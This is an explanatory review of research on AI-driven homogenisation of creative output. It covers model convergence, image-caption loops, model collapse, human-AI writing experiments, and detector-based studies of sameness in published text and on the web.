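The best evidence on recent models suggests that different companies' models are becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Wenger's group, tested 68 models that 12 companies released between March 2023 and July 2026. It compared models that different companies released at around the same time. On the uses test, average similarity rose from about 0.50 among the oldest models to above 0.60 among the newest. On 100 requests based on what real chatbot users had typed, similarity rose only from about 0.66 to just under 0.68.

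Patel and colleagues did not test any people, but Wenger and Kenett's 102 people scored 0.26 on the uses test with the same embedding program. The gap between models and people therefore seems to have widened, though the objects and instructions differed. Some of the rise may come from newer models writing longer answers, since similarity went up slightly when Wenger and Kenett's wording drew longer answers from the models.

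In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to each of their 100 requests from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

Those figures look alarming partly because the paper compares them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. Any answers to the same request will be more alike than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas score above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some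 sameness remains after a fairer comparison. Neither group collected answers from people.

Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time, which they say models answer with either a river or a weaver. In their own data the river's share was 90%, so the answers were more alike than that description suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and a river appeared in 81% of the answers and a weaver in 14%. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and many people would probably say "river" too.

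### Pictures that drift towards the same themes

AI output can also grow more alike when systems work from each other's output. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, linked two models from 2023, the image generator Stable Diffusion XL and the captioning model LLaVA. The generator drew a scene from one sentence, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, the generator drew that description, and so on for 100 rounds. They ran this loop 700 times, using 100 very different starting sentences at seven temperature settings each.

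One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents. The first picture showed what might be a politician in front of a newspaper. Later ones showed people reading in a library, and the last showed a luxurious red room. Across all runs, the final pictures fell into twelve groups, including stormy lighthouses, cities at night, gothic cathedrals, palaces, village scenes and food. Raising the temperature made the pictures change more from round to round but did not prevent the drift.

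The sorting method needs the number of groups set in advance, and the researchers chose twelve because adding more groups beyond that made little difference. When they sorted the runs at each temperature separately, they got between 14 and 20 groups. Some groups are also very broad, such as landscapes and animals. The study doesn't report how many groups the starting sentences would have made, so we can't say exactly how much variety the loop removed.

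Hintze and colleagues tested 16 pairings of four image generators with four captioning models, repeatedly turning pictures into captions and back, and all drifted to similar themes. The captioning model affected how much the content changed per round far more than the image generator did, so much of the drift probably happens when a picture is described in 50 words. According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, Hintze blames the training data, which reflects what people like to photograph. In loops of up to 1,000 rounds, pictures sometimes switched abruptly from one generic theme to another.

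Elgammal wrote about this experiment, in which neither model learned from the loop's output and no person was there to reject repetitive images, such as yet another lighthouse. Hintze and colleagues cite experiments from the 1930s onwards in which stories that people retold from memory also drifted, towards what the tellers expected. They did not run a human chain alongside their own, so the experiment can't show that AI drifts faster or further than people do.

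A second study of such loops, *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), found that successive pictures usually became very similar from the second round onwards. This shows that a loop settles quickly, but not whether different loops settle on the same picture. Nobody seems to have rerun the Hintze experiment with the latest image models. In the nearest check, which was very small, *ACVA-Bench* (2026) asked GPT-Image-2, a much newer model, for three pictures each of marriage and freedom. Rings and hearts kept recurring for marriage, and released birds or open arms for freedom, while other models showed both in different ways.

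### When AI learns from AI

In model collapse, models get steadily worse because they learn from the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues brought the idea to wide attention in Nature in 2024, with experiments that included OPT-125m, a small language model from 2022. They found that rare kinds of content disappear first.

An invented example shows why. Suppose 5% of human stories are ghost stories, and each model writes them only 80% as often as they appear in its training data, because models favour the typical. The first model learns from human stories alone, so 4% of its stories are ghost stories. What happens next depends on what later models learn from:

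| Training data for later models | 2nd model | 5th model | 10th model | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's stories | 3.2% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10% human stories, 90% previous model's | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Half human, half previous model's | 3.6% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| All earlier stories, human and AI | 3.6% | 3.1% | 2.7% | Keeps falling, ever more slowly |

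Later research broadly agrees. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on AI output, but that a large enough share of human data keeps them stable. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that such collapse is inevitable in a simplified statistical case and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. But in the example, 1% human stories would halt the decline only when ghost stories had fallen to about 0.2%. A model can therefore avoid collapse and still lose most of what was rare, which is the greater concern for culture.

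AI companies usually add new text to what they already have, which is closer to the last row of the table than the first. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) says that adding to the old data and replacing it can have sharply different results, citing Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024). But it cites Barzilai and Shamir (2025), who showed that adding data prevents collapse only under certain conditions. In 2026 researchers were still working out how much human data is enough to prevent collapse, which depends partly on how good the first model is and how fast the training data grow.

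Model collapse does not always make output more uniform. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied diffusion models, the kind that generates most AI pictures. With only 10% fresh data in each training round, errors built up and the output spread out instead of narrowing.

All this evidence comes from mathematics and from loops that researchers set up on purpose. In *SIGMA* (2026), for example, a language model writes its own continuations of real texts, and the next version trains on them. Companies filter their training data, so their chatbots may fare better, but they rarely say how much of that data AI wrote. If models are learning from each other's output, that could help explain why Patel and colleagues found them growing more alike, though the study could not separate this from other causes, such as shared human data.

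### Ways to restore variety

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of remedies, eight studies of product ideas reported in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*. In 2021, before ChatGPT, they asked 50 MBA students to invent products for college students that would sell for $50 or less. In 2023 they gave GPT-4 the same task and compared 200 of its ideas with 200 of the students' ideas.

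GPT-4's ideas were better on average. Young adults said how likely they were to buy each product, which the researchers converted to an average probability of 40% for the students' ideas and 46% to 49% for GPT-4's. Of the 40 best ideas, 35 came from GPT-4. Better-written pitches don't explain this, because having AI rewrite the students' pitches made no significant difference. Raters found GPT-4's ideas slightly less novel. GPT-4's ideas were also much more alike than the students', and most of this difference in variety remained after AI had rewritten every idea in the same style. In the fifth study, Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed data from three earlier papers on GPT-3 and GPT-4 alongside their own and found that AI ideas were less varied in every comparison.

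They then tried to restore the variety. Most of the attempts used GPT-4o, from August 2024:

| Source of the ideas | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.23 |
| Equal shares from four companies' models | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o, with random personas | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone (April 2024) | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems taken from students' ideas | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o, with random design constraints | 0.27 |
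| GPT-4o, no special instructions | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, told twice to make each idea bolder | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per new conversation | 0.55 |

Giving the model a persona, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, worked well because a new starting point led to new ideas. Pooling four companies' models produced ideas about as varied as the students', but this was mostly due to the models chosen rather than the pooling. Three of the four, including GPT-4 Turbo, already scored 0.24 or 0.25 on their own. Asking GPT-4o for bolder ideas made them less varied, because it kept adding similar features, especially scents.

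The last row matters most for culture because it resembles a thousand people each asking a chatbot for one idea in separate conversations. In the other rows, GPT-4o mostly wrote many ideas in one conversation, where it could see its earlier ideas and avoid repeating them, so those scores probably make AI look more varied than it is in ordinary use.

Generating more ideas helped less than Terwiesch and colleagues imply. For each student idea, they looked for the most similar idea in a pool from GPT-4o. The closest match had an average similarity of 0.45 with 100 ideas in the pool and 0.52 with 1,000, which they describe as approaching human-level coverage. Adding ideas can never make the closest match worse, so some improvement was to be expected, and tenfold more ideas brought only a small one. For the student idea that was hardest to match, similarity barely rose.

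Variety in human ideas isn't always valuable. People were less interested in buying a student's idea the further it was from anything GPT-4 suggested. Students and GPT-4 produced equal numbers of ideas above the median for both novelty and appeal. A company choosing one product might therefore lose little by using AI, but a culture in which everyone uses it could still become more uniform.

The newest model in the study is Gemini 2.0 Pro, from February 2025. Terwiesch and colleagues found that later models mostly gave more varied ideas than GPT-4. They measured variety within one model's ideas, while Patel and colleagues, whose findings seem to contradict theirs, measured resemblance between different companies' models. Each company's model may be giving more varied ideas while the companies' models become more alike. If so, pooling ideas from different models will work less well than it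 did in this study.

In other tests, instructions also increased variety but didn't close the gap. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased variety. Wenger and Kenett told models to be bold and promised them $200 for the highest score, and similarity on the uses test fell from 0.54 to 0.42, compared with 0.26 for people. Telling the models to be bland and soulless also lowered it slightly, to 0.51, so some of the drop may come from giving any unusual instruction. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that creative prompts made individual ideas more novel, but that different models still converged on digital and technological solutions.

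Few people will write personas for their chatbot, so changing the models themselves would reach more users. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduces DARLING, a training method that rewards answers for being both good and different from each other. The researchers used it to train two models from Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 family, then tested them on competition mathematics. Compared with a standard training method, DARLING raised the share of problems solved in a single attempt by 3.5% for the smaller model and 1.9% for the larger one. It raised the share solved at least once in 128 attempts, a measure that favors trying different approaches, by 7.6% and 10.2%.

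This is good evidence that a model's output can become more varied without getting worse, at least in mathematics. Doing the same for stories is harder, because a computer can check a proof or a sum but can't distinguish a fresh plot from one that is just odd. A company that trained its chatbot this way would also have to accept that some users prefer the typical answer.

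## Experiments in which people write and invent with AI

In most experiments that compare people doing a creative task with AI to people doing it without, the work done with AI is more alike. The effect is usually much smaller than tests of AI working alone would suggest, and those tests can't show how much of the similarity in AI's output carries over when people write with it.

### Eight-sentence stories

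In the best-known experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each writer a topic (an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet) and a level of help. Of the writers, 95 worked alone, 100 could ask for one idea from GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model in 2023), and 98 could ask for up to five. Each idea was a three-sentence plot that writers could read but not paste. Nearly nine in ten of those who could ask for an idea did so.

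Another 600 people then each rated six stories on nine-point scales, without knowing which writers had help from AI. "Usefulness" meant how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book.

| Change compared with writers working alone | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, out of 100 | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

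Stories written with five ideas scored about 0.3 points higher for novelty and 0.45 higher for usefulness. Readers also found them better written, more enjoyable and more likely to have a twist, but no funnier.

Weaker writers gained the most from AI ideas. Before writing, everyone listed ten unrelated words, a test Doshi and Hauser used as a rough measure of natural creativity. Among the lowest scorers, receiving five AI ideas raised the novelty of their stories by 10.7% and the usefulness by 11.5%, and readers rated the stories up to 26.6% better written. The highest scorers gained almost nothing because readers already liked their stories. With five ideas, low and high scorers ended up about level.

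The increase in similarity is harder to judge. Doshi and Hauser report that it equals 9% to 11% of the gap between the most and least typical stories that people wrote alone. That gap depends on only the two most extreme stories out of 95, so it is a poor basis for comparison. The increase was less than one point out of 100, which is probably too small for someone reading a few stories to notice.

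The stories resembled each other because writers stayed close to the GPT-4 ideas they had read, and those ideas were alike because they all came from one model. Their stories were about 5% closer to the idea they had read than unaided stories were to a random idea on the same topic. A writer with a dull plot did better by using GPT-4's instead, but her story became more like everyone else's.

Doshi and Hauser's experiment may have exaggerated this effect, because every idea on a topic came from the same one-sentence request, whereas real writers phrase their own requests. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) used the same request to get 30 plots from GPT-4, and compared them with 300 plots from ten AI personas. Using varied personas made the plots less alike, as it had with GPT-4o's product ideas.

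### Is it a social dilemma?

Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma such as overfishing, in which each person gains by doing something that leaves everyone worse off if they all do it. The experiment did not measure the number that determines whether AI stories fit this pattern.

Suppose 100 writers each publish a story, and a story written without AI has an appeal of 5 out of 9. Using AI raises the appeal of a writer's own story by 0.4, roughly the gain in the experiment. But each AI-assisted story also makes readers slightly more tired of stories, which lowers the appeal of each of the 100 stories by 0.01.

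| Writers using AI | Appeal of a story written alone | Appeal of a story written with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | – |
| 1 | 4.99 | 5.39 |
| 50 | 4.50 | 4.90 |
| 100 | – | 4.40 |

A writer who switches to AI raises the appeal of their own story by 0.39, however many others have switched. But when all 100 writers use AI, every story is less appealing than it was at the start. If each AI-assisted story lowered the appeal of every story by only 0.002, all the stories would end up at 5.2, and writers would be better off all using AI. At 0.004, they would break even.

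The experiment gives a good estimate of the 0.4 but no estimate of the 0.01. Each reader saw only six stories, two on each topic, chosen at random from all three groups, so nobody read a large number of AI-assisted stories and got bored.

In the table, sameness reduces the appeal of a story written without AI as much as that of the others. If readers tired only of stories with typical AI plots, a writer could gain by avoiding AI, as in the earlier example of heists and ghost stories, and this would partly resolve the dilemma.

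Two other results suggest that writers may not take up AI as readily as the dilemma predicts. Writers with AI ideas didn't rate their own stories any higher than writers without them did, so they may not realise that AI helps them. And when readers learned that a writer had received AI ideas, they credited the writer with at least a quarter less ownership of the story. However, the best writers gained nothing from AI ideas but asked for them as often as the weakest did, so people evidently use AI even when it doesn't improve their work.

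### The average across experiments

The largest review of such experiments, De Rooij and Biskjaer's *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), found a small loss of variety. It combined 61 estimates from 19 studies that compared people who used AI with people who did not. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average increase in similarity at 0.33 standard deviations. A typical piece made with AI would therefore resemble the rest of its set more than about 63% of unaided pieces resemble theirs. Journals' preference for significant results does not seem to explain the finding.

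The increase was larger when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, than when they listed uses for a paperclip. This is likely because people rely more on predictable AI suggestions when a task demands specific solutions, according to *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026). The increase for writing and visual art did not differ clearly from the increase for tasks like the paperclip one. The review covers mostly text and has too little on music to support any conclusion about it.

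An earlier review, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), estimated that working with AI reduces variety by 0.86 SD, much more than the newer estimate of 0.33 SD. The earlier estimate comes from only six experiments in four studies, and one of the four appears to compare people's stories with stories that AI systems wrote alone, which doesn't test the effect of working with AI. The review's figures imply that about two-thirds of such experiments would find a loss of between 0.3 and 1.4 SD, and the average falls to 0.66 SD without the most extreme experiment. The newer estimate is probably a better guide because it draws on many more studies.

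Holzner and colleagues also tested whether AI improves each person's work, and found weaker evidence than Doshi and Hauser's results suggest. Across 21 comparisons, people's work was 0.27 SD more creative with AI. But the gain was 0.65 SD for the general public and about zero for academics and business people, and it was only 0.05 SD in creative writing. In many cases, therefore, there may be a loss of variety without the gain to each writer that would make it a dilemma.

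### Indian essays that drift towards American ones

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) examined whose style survives when writing becomes less varied, which an average loss of variety does not show. The study had 60 participants in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks off. For a randomly chosen group, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, suggested the next few words as they typed, and they could press a key to accept.

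The average similarity between an Indian's piece and an American's on the same subject was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. To see which group's writing had shifted, Agarwal and colleagues compared pieces written with AI in one country with pieces written without it in the other. With AI, Indians' writing moved towards Americans' unaided writing by 0.22 SD, and Americans' writing moved towards Indians' unaided writing by 0.12 SD. Both shifts are small, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between them could be due to chance.

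A second test supports the finding. A simple program that classified writers as Indian or American was right 91% of the time when they wrote without AI and 84% when they wrote with it. For the emails, which rarely mention anything obviously Indian or American, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. That is only slightly better than always guessing "Indian", which would have been right for 55% of the people with AI. The email result is imprecise because only 65 people wrote one with AI.

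In these examples, the writing done with AI has less cultural detail. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who used AI, wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which could describe almost any holiday. A piece on biryani written without AI named the Malabar style and its nutmeg, while one written with AI praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices".

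GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Sushi appeared in three of the 36 Indian essays written with AI and in none of the 24 written without it. Christmas appeared in 13.9% of the essays written with AI and 12.5% of those written without it, so most people ignored a suggestion that was plainly wrong for them. They may be less likely to reject a phrase that is only bland.

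Agarwal and colleagues treated each pair of essays as separate evidence, which gave them nearly 7,000 pairs from 118 people. One unusual writer affects dozens of pairs, so the reported statistics overstate how certain the results are. Indian participants also took 53% of their text from the AI, compared with 42% for Americans. Their larger shift may come partly from this heavier use, as well as from the model's American tendencies.

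Grammar correction does not seem to explain this, since the suggestions did not significantly reduce errors in the Indian essays. They did make Indian writers' vocabulary more varied within each essay, up to the American level.

### After the AI is gone

If people only borrow AI's ideas, variety should return as soon as they stop using it, but some of the sameness should remain if AI changes how they think. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a week-long experiment with 61 Chinese students. All the students worked alone on the first and seventh days. On the five days between, 31 used ChatGPT running on GPT-4 and the other 30 still worked alone. Each day they listed unusual uses for an object and solved a product design problem. A month after the experiment, they listed uses for a sponge.

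| Average similarity of uses for an object | ChatGPT group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, nobody has AI | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Days 2 to 6, ChatGPT group has AI | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Day 7, nobody has AI | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Day 30, nobody has AI | 0.39 | 0.33 |

While the ChatGPT group had access to AI, their ideas were much more alike than the comparison group's. Most of that gap disappeared on the first day without AI, but a smaller one remained a month later. Liu, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the boost to creativity did not last, although the ideas remained more similar.

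The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. A habit picked up in five days should fade, yet the gap was twice as large on day 30 as on day 7. The last test was a follow-up survey, and if students answered it at home, some who had got used to ChatGPT may have used it again. Another measure, a map of the students' ideas, showed the two groups spread equally widely on day 7. The first half is also uncertain, because one table shows the ChatGPT group with significantly more novel ideas on day 30 and another shows no difference.

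De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs that the effect persisted in the few studies that gave people a new task afterwards, but they call this evidence preliminary. People who have seen a hundred ChatGPT ideas could plausibly remember some of them. The effect would have to last for months, in far more than 61 people, to matter much for culture.

### Paying people to be different

Doshi and Hauser offered their writers no reward for a good or original story, and people with nothing to gain may well settle for the first decent idea. Novelists and advertising agencies have more reason to stand out. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested whether such incentives matter. In one trial, 200 people wrote a short story, and in another, 400 wrote a pitch for a digital camera. In each trial, half the participants could chat freely with GPT-5 Mini while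 writing. Separately, half could win a bonus for being among the most original, and the other half for meeting a set standard of quality.

Nearly everyone who had AI asked it for a complete draft, and these drafts were strikingly similar. Many stories opened with "I woke up in". But few people handed in a draft unchanged. On measures of similarity in meaning and style, the first drafts were on average 43% more alike than the final versions. Even so, the final versions were significantly more alike than work by people without AI on 19 of 28 such comparisons.

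Among people using AI, those who could win the originality bonus wrote more varied pitches than those rewarded for quality, on six of seven measures. For the stories, the difference went the same way but could have been chance. The bonus didn't fully restore the variety of people working alone in either trial. The pitches became more varied mainly because writers used less of the AI's text. By one measure, the typical writer took 67% of a pitch from the AI when rewarded for originality and 87% when rewarded for quality.

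The bonus may have had a smaller effect than this suggests. The quality score for the pitches depended partly on how well they described the camera's features, which everyone got from the same list. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore exist because the quality reward made people's pitches more alike. The originality group also read that they were in a competition, while the quality group in the story trial read that they were starting a writing class.

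In the story trial, writers who took little of the AI's text showed no clear loss of variety compared with people without AI, even though they sent the chatbot nearly three messages each on average. But these writers chose to take little, and may have had stronger ideas to begin with. People with more experience of AI took more of its text. Experience may cause this reliance, which would be a bad sign, but it could equally be that people who like AI's writing use AI more.

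### What the experiments leave out

In most of these experiments, people without AI see no one else's ideas, whereas writers outside the laboratory borrow from each other all the time. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) found a more hopeful result when the control group also saw ideas. Participants saw examples of unusual uses for an object before suggesting one of their own. Some saw only earlier participants' ideas, and others saw a mixture that included ideas from ChatGPT. The groups that saw many AI ideas produced more varied sets of ideas, though their individual ideas were no more creative. Holzner and colleagues include this experiment, which had 844 participants, in their comparison of AI with human creativity, but not among the four studies behind their estimate of lost variety.

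The result makes sense if people copy whatever examples they see. A group that sees only its own earlier ideas may keep repeating them, and ChatGPT can introduce ideas from outside the group. This should work best while AI ideas are rare, because another one adds little if most of the ideas people see are already AI-assisted.

Each of these experiments also gave everyone the same model, while real writers use several. This probably exaggerates the sameness only slightly, since different companies' models give such similar answers. The writers also never saw each other's work, which is a more serious limitation, because someone who reads three stories that open with "I woke up in" is likely to change her own first line.

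There was no editor or audience either. Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 stories and prints ten. If the editor looks for stories unlike the others, the printed ten could be as varied as ever, even if the 1,000 have become much more alike. If she instead picks the stories with the highest average ratings from readers, like the ratings Doshi and Hauser's judges gave, she may end up with ten polished stories with the same plot. The variety of what people read can therefore change by a different amount than the variety of what they write.

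In almost all of the experiments, amateurs wrote very short pieces in one short sitting. A novelist working on a book for months has time to discard her first idea, but she also has thousands more chances to accept an AI suggestion. Newer systems can write the whole book from a single request. Doshi and Hauser's writers had to compose all eight sentences themselves, so the experiment could not show how much variety remains when people add nothing of their own.

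## Sameness in published writing and on the web

Researchers have compared large collections of stories, news and research published before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to see whether writing is becoming more alike. Most found some loss of variety, but the size of the loss depends on how they measured it, and in some collections it began before ChatGPT.

### How to tell whether AI wrote a text

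Writers seldom say when they have used AI, so researchers have to estimate how much of a collection AI wrote. One kind of detector measures how predictable a text is. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" is a likely next word and "damp" is an unlikely one. AI-written text is predictable because language models mostly pick likely words. Binoculars, a detector of this kind, compares a text's predictability with how predictable a model's own writing would be at the same points, so that an odd subject doesn't make AI text look human. Other detectors, such as Pangram's, are trained on many texts labelled as human or AI.

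Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested four AI-text detectors in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. On texts of ten words or fewer, Binoculars caught 62% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 35% of the human ones. At 11 to 50 words it caught 97% but still flagged 18% of human texts, and above 50 words it made almost no mistakes. Pangram made none above 50 words, although it missed text from two old OpenAI models. The tests used only 20 AI texts and 20 human texts at each length, so a detector that made no mistakes in them could still make occasional ones.

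Even a low error rate matters when a detector is used to judge individuals. If it wrongly flags 1% of human texts, a university that checks 10,000 honest essays will falsely accuse 100 students. Earlier research found that detectors are biased against people writing in a second language, so these students are more likely to be accused.

Detector errors matter less for whole collections, because researchers can correct for them. If a detector flags 35% of a collection, catches 95% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, the true share of AI texts is about 36%. If it catches only 80% of AI texts, the true share is about 43%. But the error rates may change over time. People who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it, and a detector would then wrongly flag more of their own work.

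Another method estimates AI use across many texts instead of judging each one. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, a 2024 paper, looked for words that suddenly became more common than earlier trends predicted. If "delve" used to appear in 1 of every 1,000 abstracts and now appears in 20, AI was probably used on at least 19 of those, and on others that don't contain the word. According to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts*, the researchers concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. This minimum could be slightly too high, since some authors may have picked up words like "delve" from reading other people's papers.

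### Stories, local news and research abstracts

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of variety in writing style. Nature Human Behaviour published it in August 2026. Sourati also led the opinion paper on how AI could make culture more uniform. The study covers 318,490 stories from a Reddit creative writing forum, 379,583 articles from Patch (a network of American local news sites) and 80,238 abstracts of computer science preprints.

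The researchers scored the complexity of each text on five features, such as how many different words it uses and how far apart related words are in its sentences. They then calculated how much the scores varied within each month. The variation is large if half the texts are plain and half are elaborate, and small if all of them are fairly elaborate.

Variation fell after ChatGPT's release in all three collections, but in different ways. Variation in Reddit stories showed no clear trend before the release and declined gradually afterwards. Abstracts had been growing more alike since 2018, and did so nearly three times as fast after the release. Patch articles had been growing slightly more varied, then became much less varied as soon as ChatGPT came out. AI is unlikely to explain such a sudden drop, because few local reporters could have been using ChatGPT within weeks of its release.

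Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of text that Binoculars flagged as AI-generated predicted later changes in variety. It did for abstracts and Reddit stories, but not for news. The Reddit result is fragile because it uses AI shares from up to 20 months earlier and the data cover only 24 months after ChatGPT's release. Something other than AI use could also explain these results, by raising the flagged share first and reducing variety later.

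This study's most quoted figure, a 21% to 50% fall in variation, comes from an experiment in which GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B, all released by April 2024, rewrote 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The prompts were neutral, such as "Rephrase the following text". Variation fell in 11 of the 12 main comparisons, significantly in ten. In the other, Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts and made them 23% more varied. Published writing has probably lost much less variety than the quoted figure suggests, because many authors don't use AI and others use it for only part of a text.

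### What AI editing does to an author's voice

The rewritten texts kept their meaning but revealed less about their authors. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess people's age, sex, politics, personality and moral values from writing such as student essays, Facebook posts and speeches in the US Congress. After AI rewrote the texts, the programs' scores fell by about 6 points out of 100 on average. Their guesses about age, already poor, became barely better than chance.

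The researchers also checked which known links between words and traits survived. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no link:

| Trait and the words linked to it | Correlation in the originals | After AI rewriting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism and negative emotion words | 0.19 | 0.20 | Kept |
| Concern for moral purity and religious words | 0.21 | 0.21 | Kept |
| Loyalty and words about friends | 0.075 | 0.060 | Lost |
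| Extraversion and pronouns | 0.064 | 0.055 | Lost |
| Age and words about the future | −0.09 | −0.04 | Lost |

"Lost" means that the link was no longer statistically significant. Two of the three lost links in the table were already very weak and became only slightly weaker, so the change is less dramatic than it sounds. AI rewriting seems to preserve the stronger markers of personality and weaken those that were already weak.

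After the rewriting, the programs also more often misclassified Republicans as Democrats, and predicted that authors were older, more often male and less empathetic than they were. These errors could mislead psychologists who study people through their writing. The researchers acknowledge that they could also protect writers from employers or governments that try to profile them.

### A third of new websites

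Dolezal and colleagues studied the web as a whole, using monthly samples of new websites from August 2022 to May 2025. The samples came from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages. They kept English pages with at least one paragraph of 100 words and ran the longest paragraph through Pangram. The share classed as AI-written or AI-assisted rose from about zero before ChatGPT to about 35% by mid-2025.

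That figure is a share of new websites, not of what people read. A site with no visitors counts as much as a newspaper's, and AI has made such sites very cheap to set up.

The researchers then asked representative samples of American adults about six feared effects of AI text, and tested whether each one grew as AI's share of new websites rose:

| Feared effect | Adults who agreed | What the researchers measured | Correlation with AI's share |
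|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and viewpoints narrow | 61% | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47, significant |
| Writing turns artificially cheerful | 72% | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56, significant |
| Errors become more common | 75% | Share of checked claims that were wrong | −0.19, not significant |
| Articles link to fewer sources | 70% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12, not significant |
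| Texts get longer and say less | 61% | How repetitive the text is | −0.02, not significant |
| Individual styles disappear | 83% | Three-letter sequences that pages share | 0.24, not significant |

The paper's figures for the question about errors add up to 110%, so the 75% may be a mistake.

There are reasons to be cautious about the two supported fears. AI pages were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than human pages, but the scores were only 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for human pages, on a scale where 1 means identical. Most pairs of pages in either group had almost nothing in common. People may also use AI mainly for certain kinds of page, such as marketing copy, which is repetitive and cheerful even when people write it. A fairer test would compare AI and human pages of the same kind.

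The accuracy finding is not very reassuring either. Fifty people each checked claims from five articles, so the test covered at most 250 articles, or seven or eight a month. It could have missed a noticeable rise in errors.

### Why the two studies disagree about style

Sourati and colleagues found that writing styles became more alike after ChatGPT, while Dolezal and colleagues found no significant change. The two studies defined style differently and sampled very different texts:

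| | Sourati and colleagues | Dolezal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Stories, local news and abstracts, each from one source | One page from each new website, on any subject |
| Period | From January 2018 to November 2024 (news to November 2023) | August 2022 to May 2025 |
| Measure of variety | How widely texts differ in complexity | How few three-letter sequences texts share |
| Result for style | Less variety | No significant change |

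Suppose a chatbot rewrites a recipe and a tenancy agreement. Both may end up with similar sentences and an equally rich vocabulary, so the first measure would show a loss of variety. But one text is still full of "onion" and the other of "landlord", so they share few three-letter sequences and the second measure would hardly change. (Dolezal and colleagues' results section describes their measure differently, as a comparison of style embeddings, which might behave differently.)

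A random set of websites includes shops, churches and gaming blogs, whose differences could hide a gradual change in how people write. Such a change is easier to see in thousands of stories from one forum. Dolezal and colleagues' samples also start only three months before ChatGPT, so they can't show earlier trends in style.

Chance is another possibility. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation needs to reach about 0.34 to be significant. The correlation of 0.24 for style is in the feared direction but below that threshold, so the result is inconclusive rather than evidence that style hasn't changed. Styles have probably become somewhat more alike within some kinds of writing, but nobody knows whether this is true of the web as a whole.

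*LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* analysed 372,793 personal statements sent to four American universities. After ChatGPT's release, the essays used a wider range of words, but their ideas became less varied and their themes less distinctive, so counting only words would have suggested that variety had risen. The shifts were largest among applicants from racial and linguistic minorities. AI may not be the only cause, because the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in June 2023, which may have changed what these applicants wrote about.

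### AI's favourite words in 34 languages

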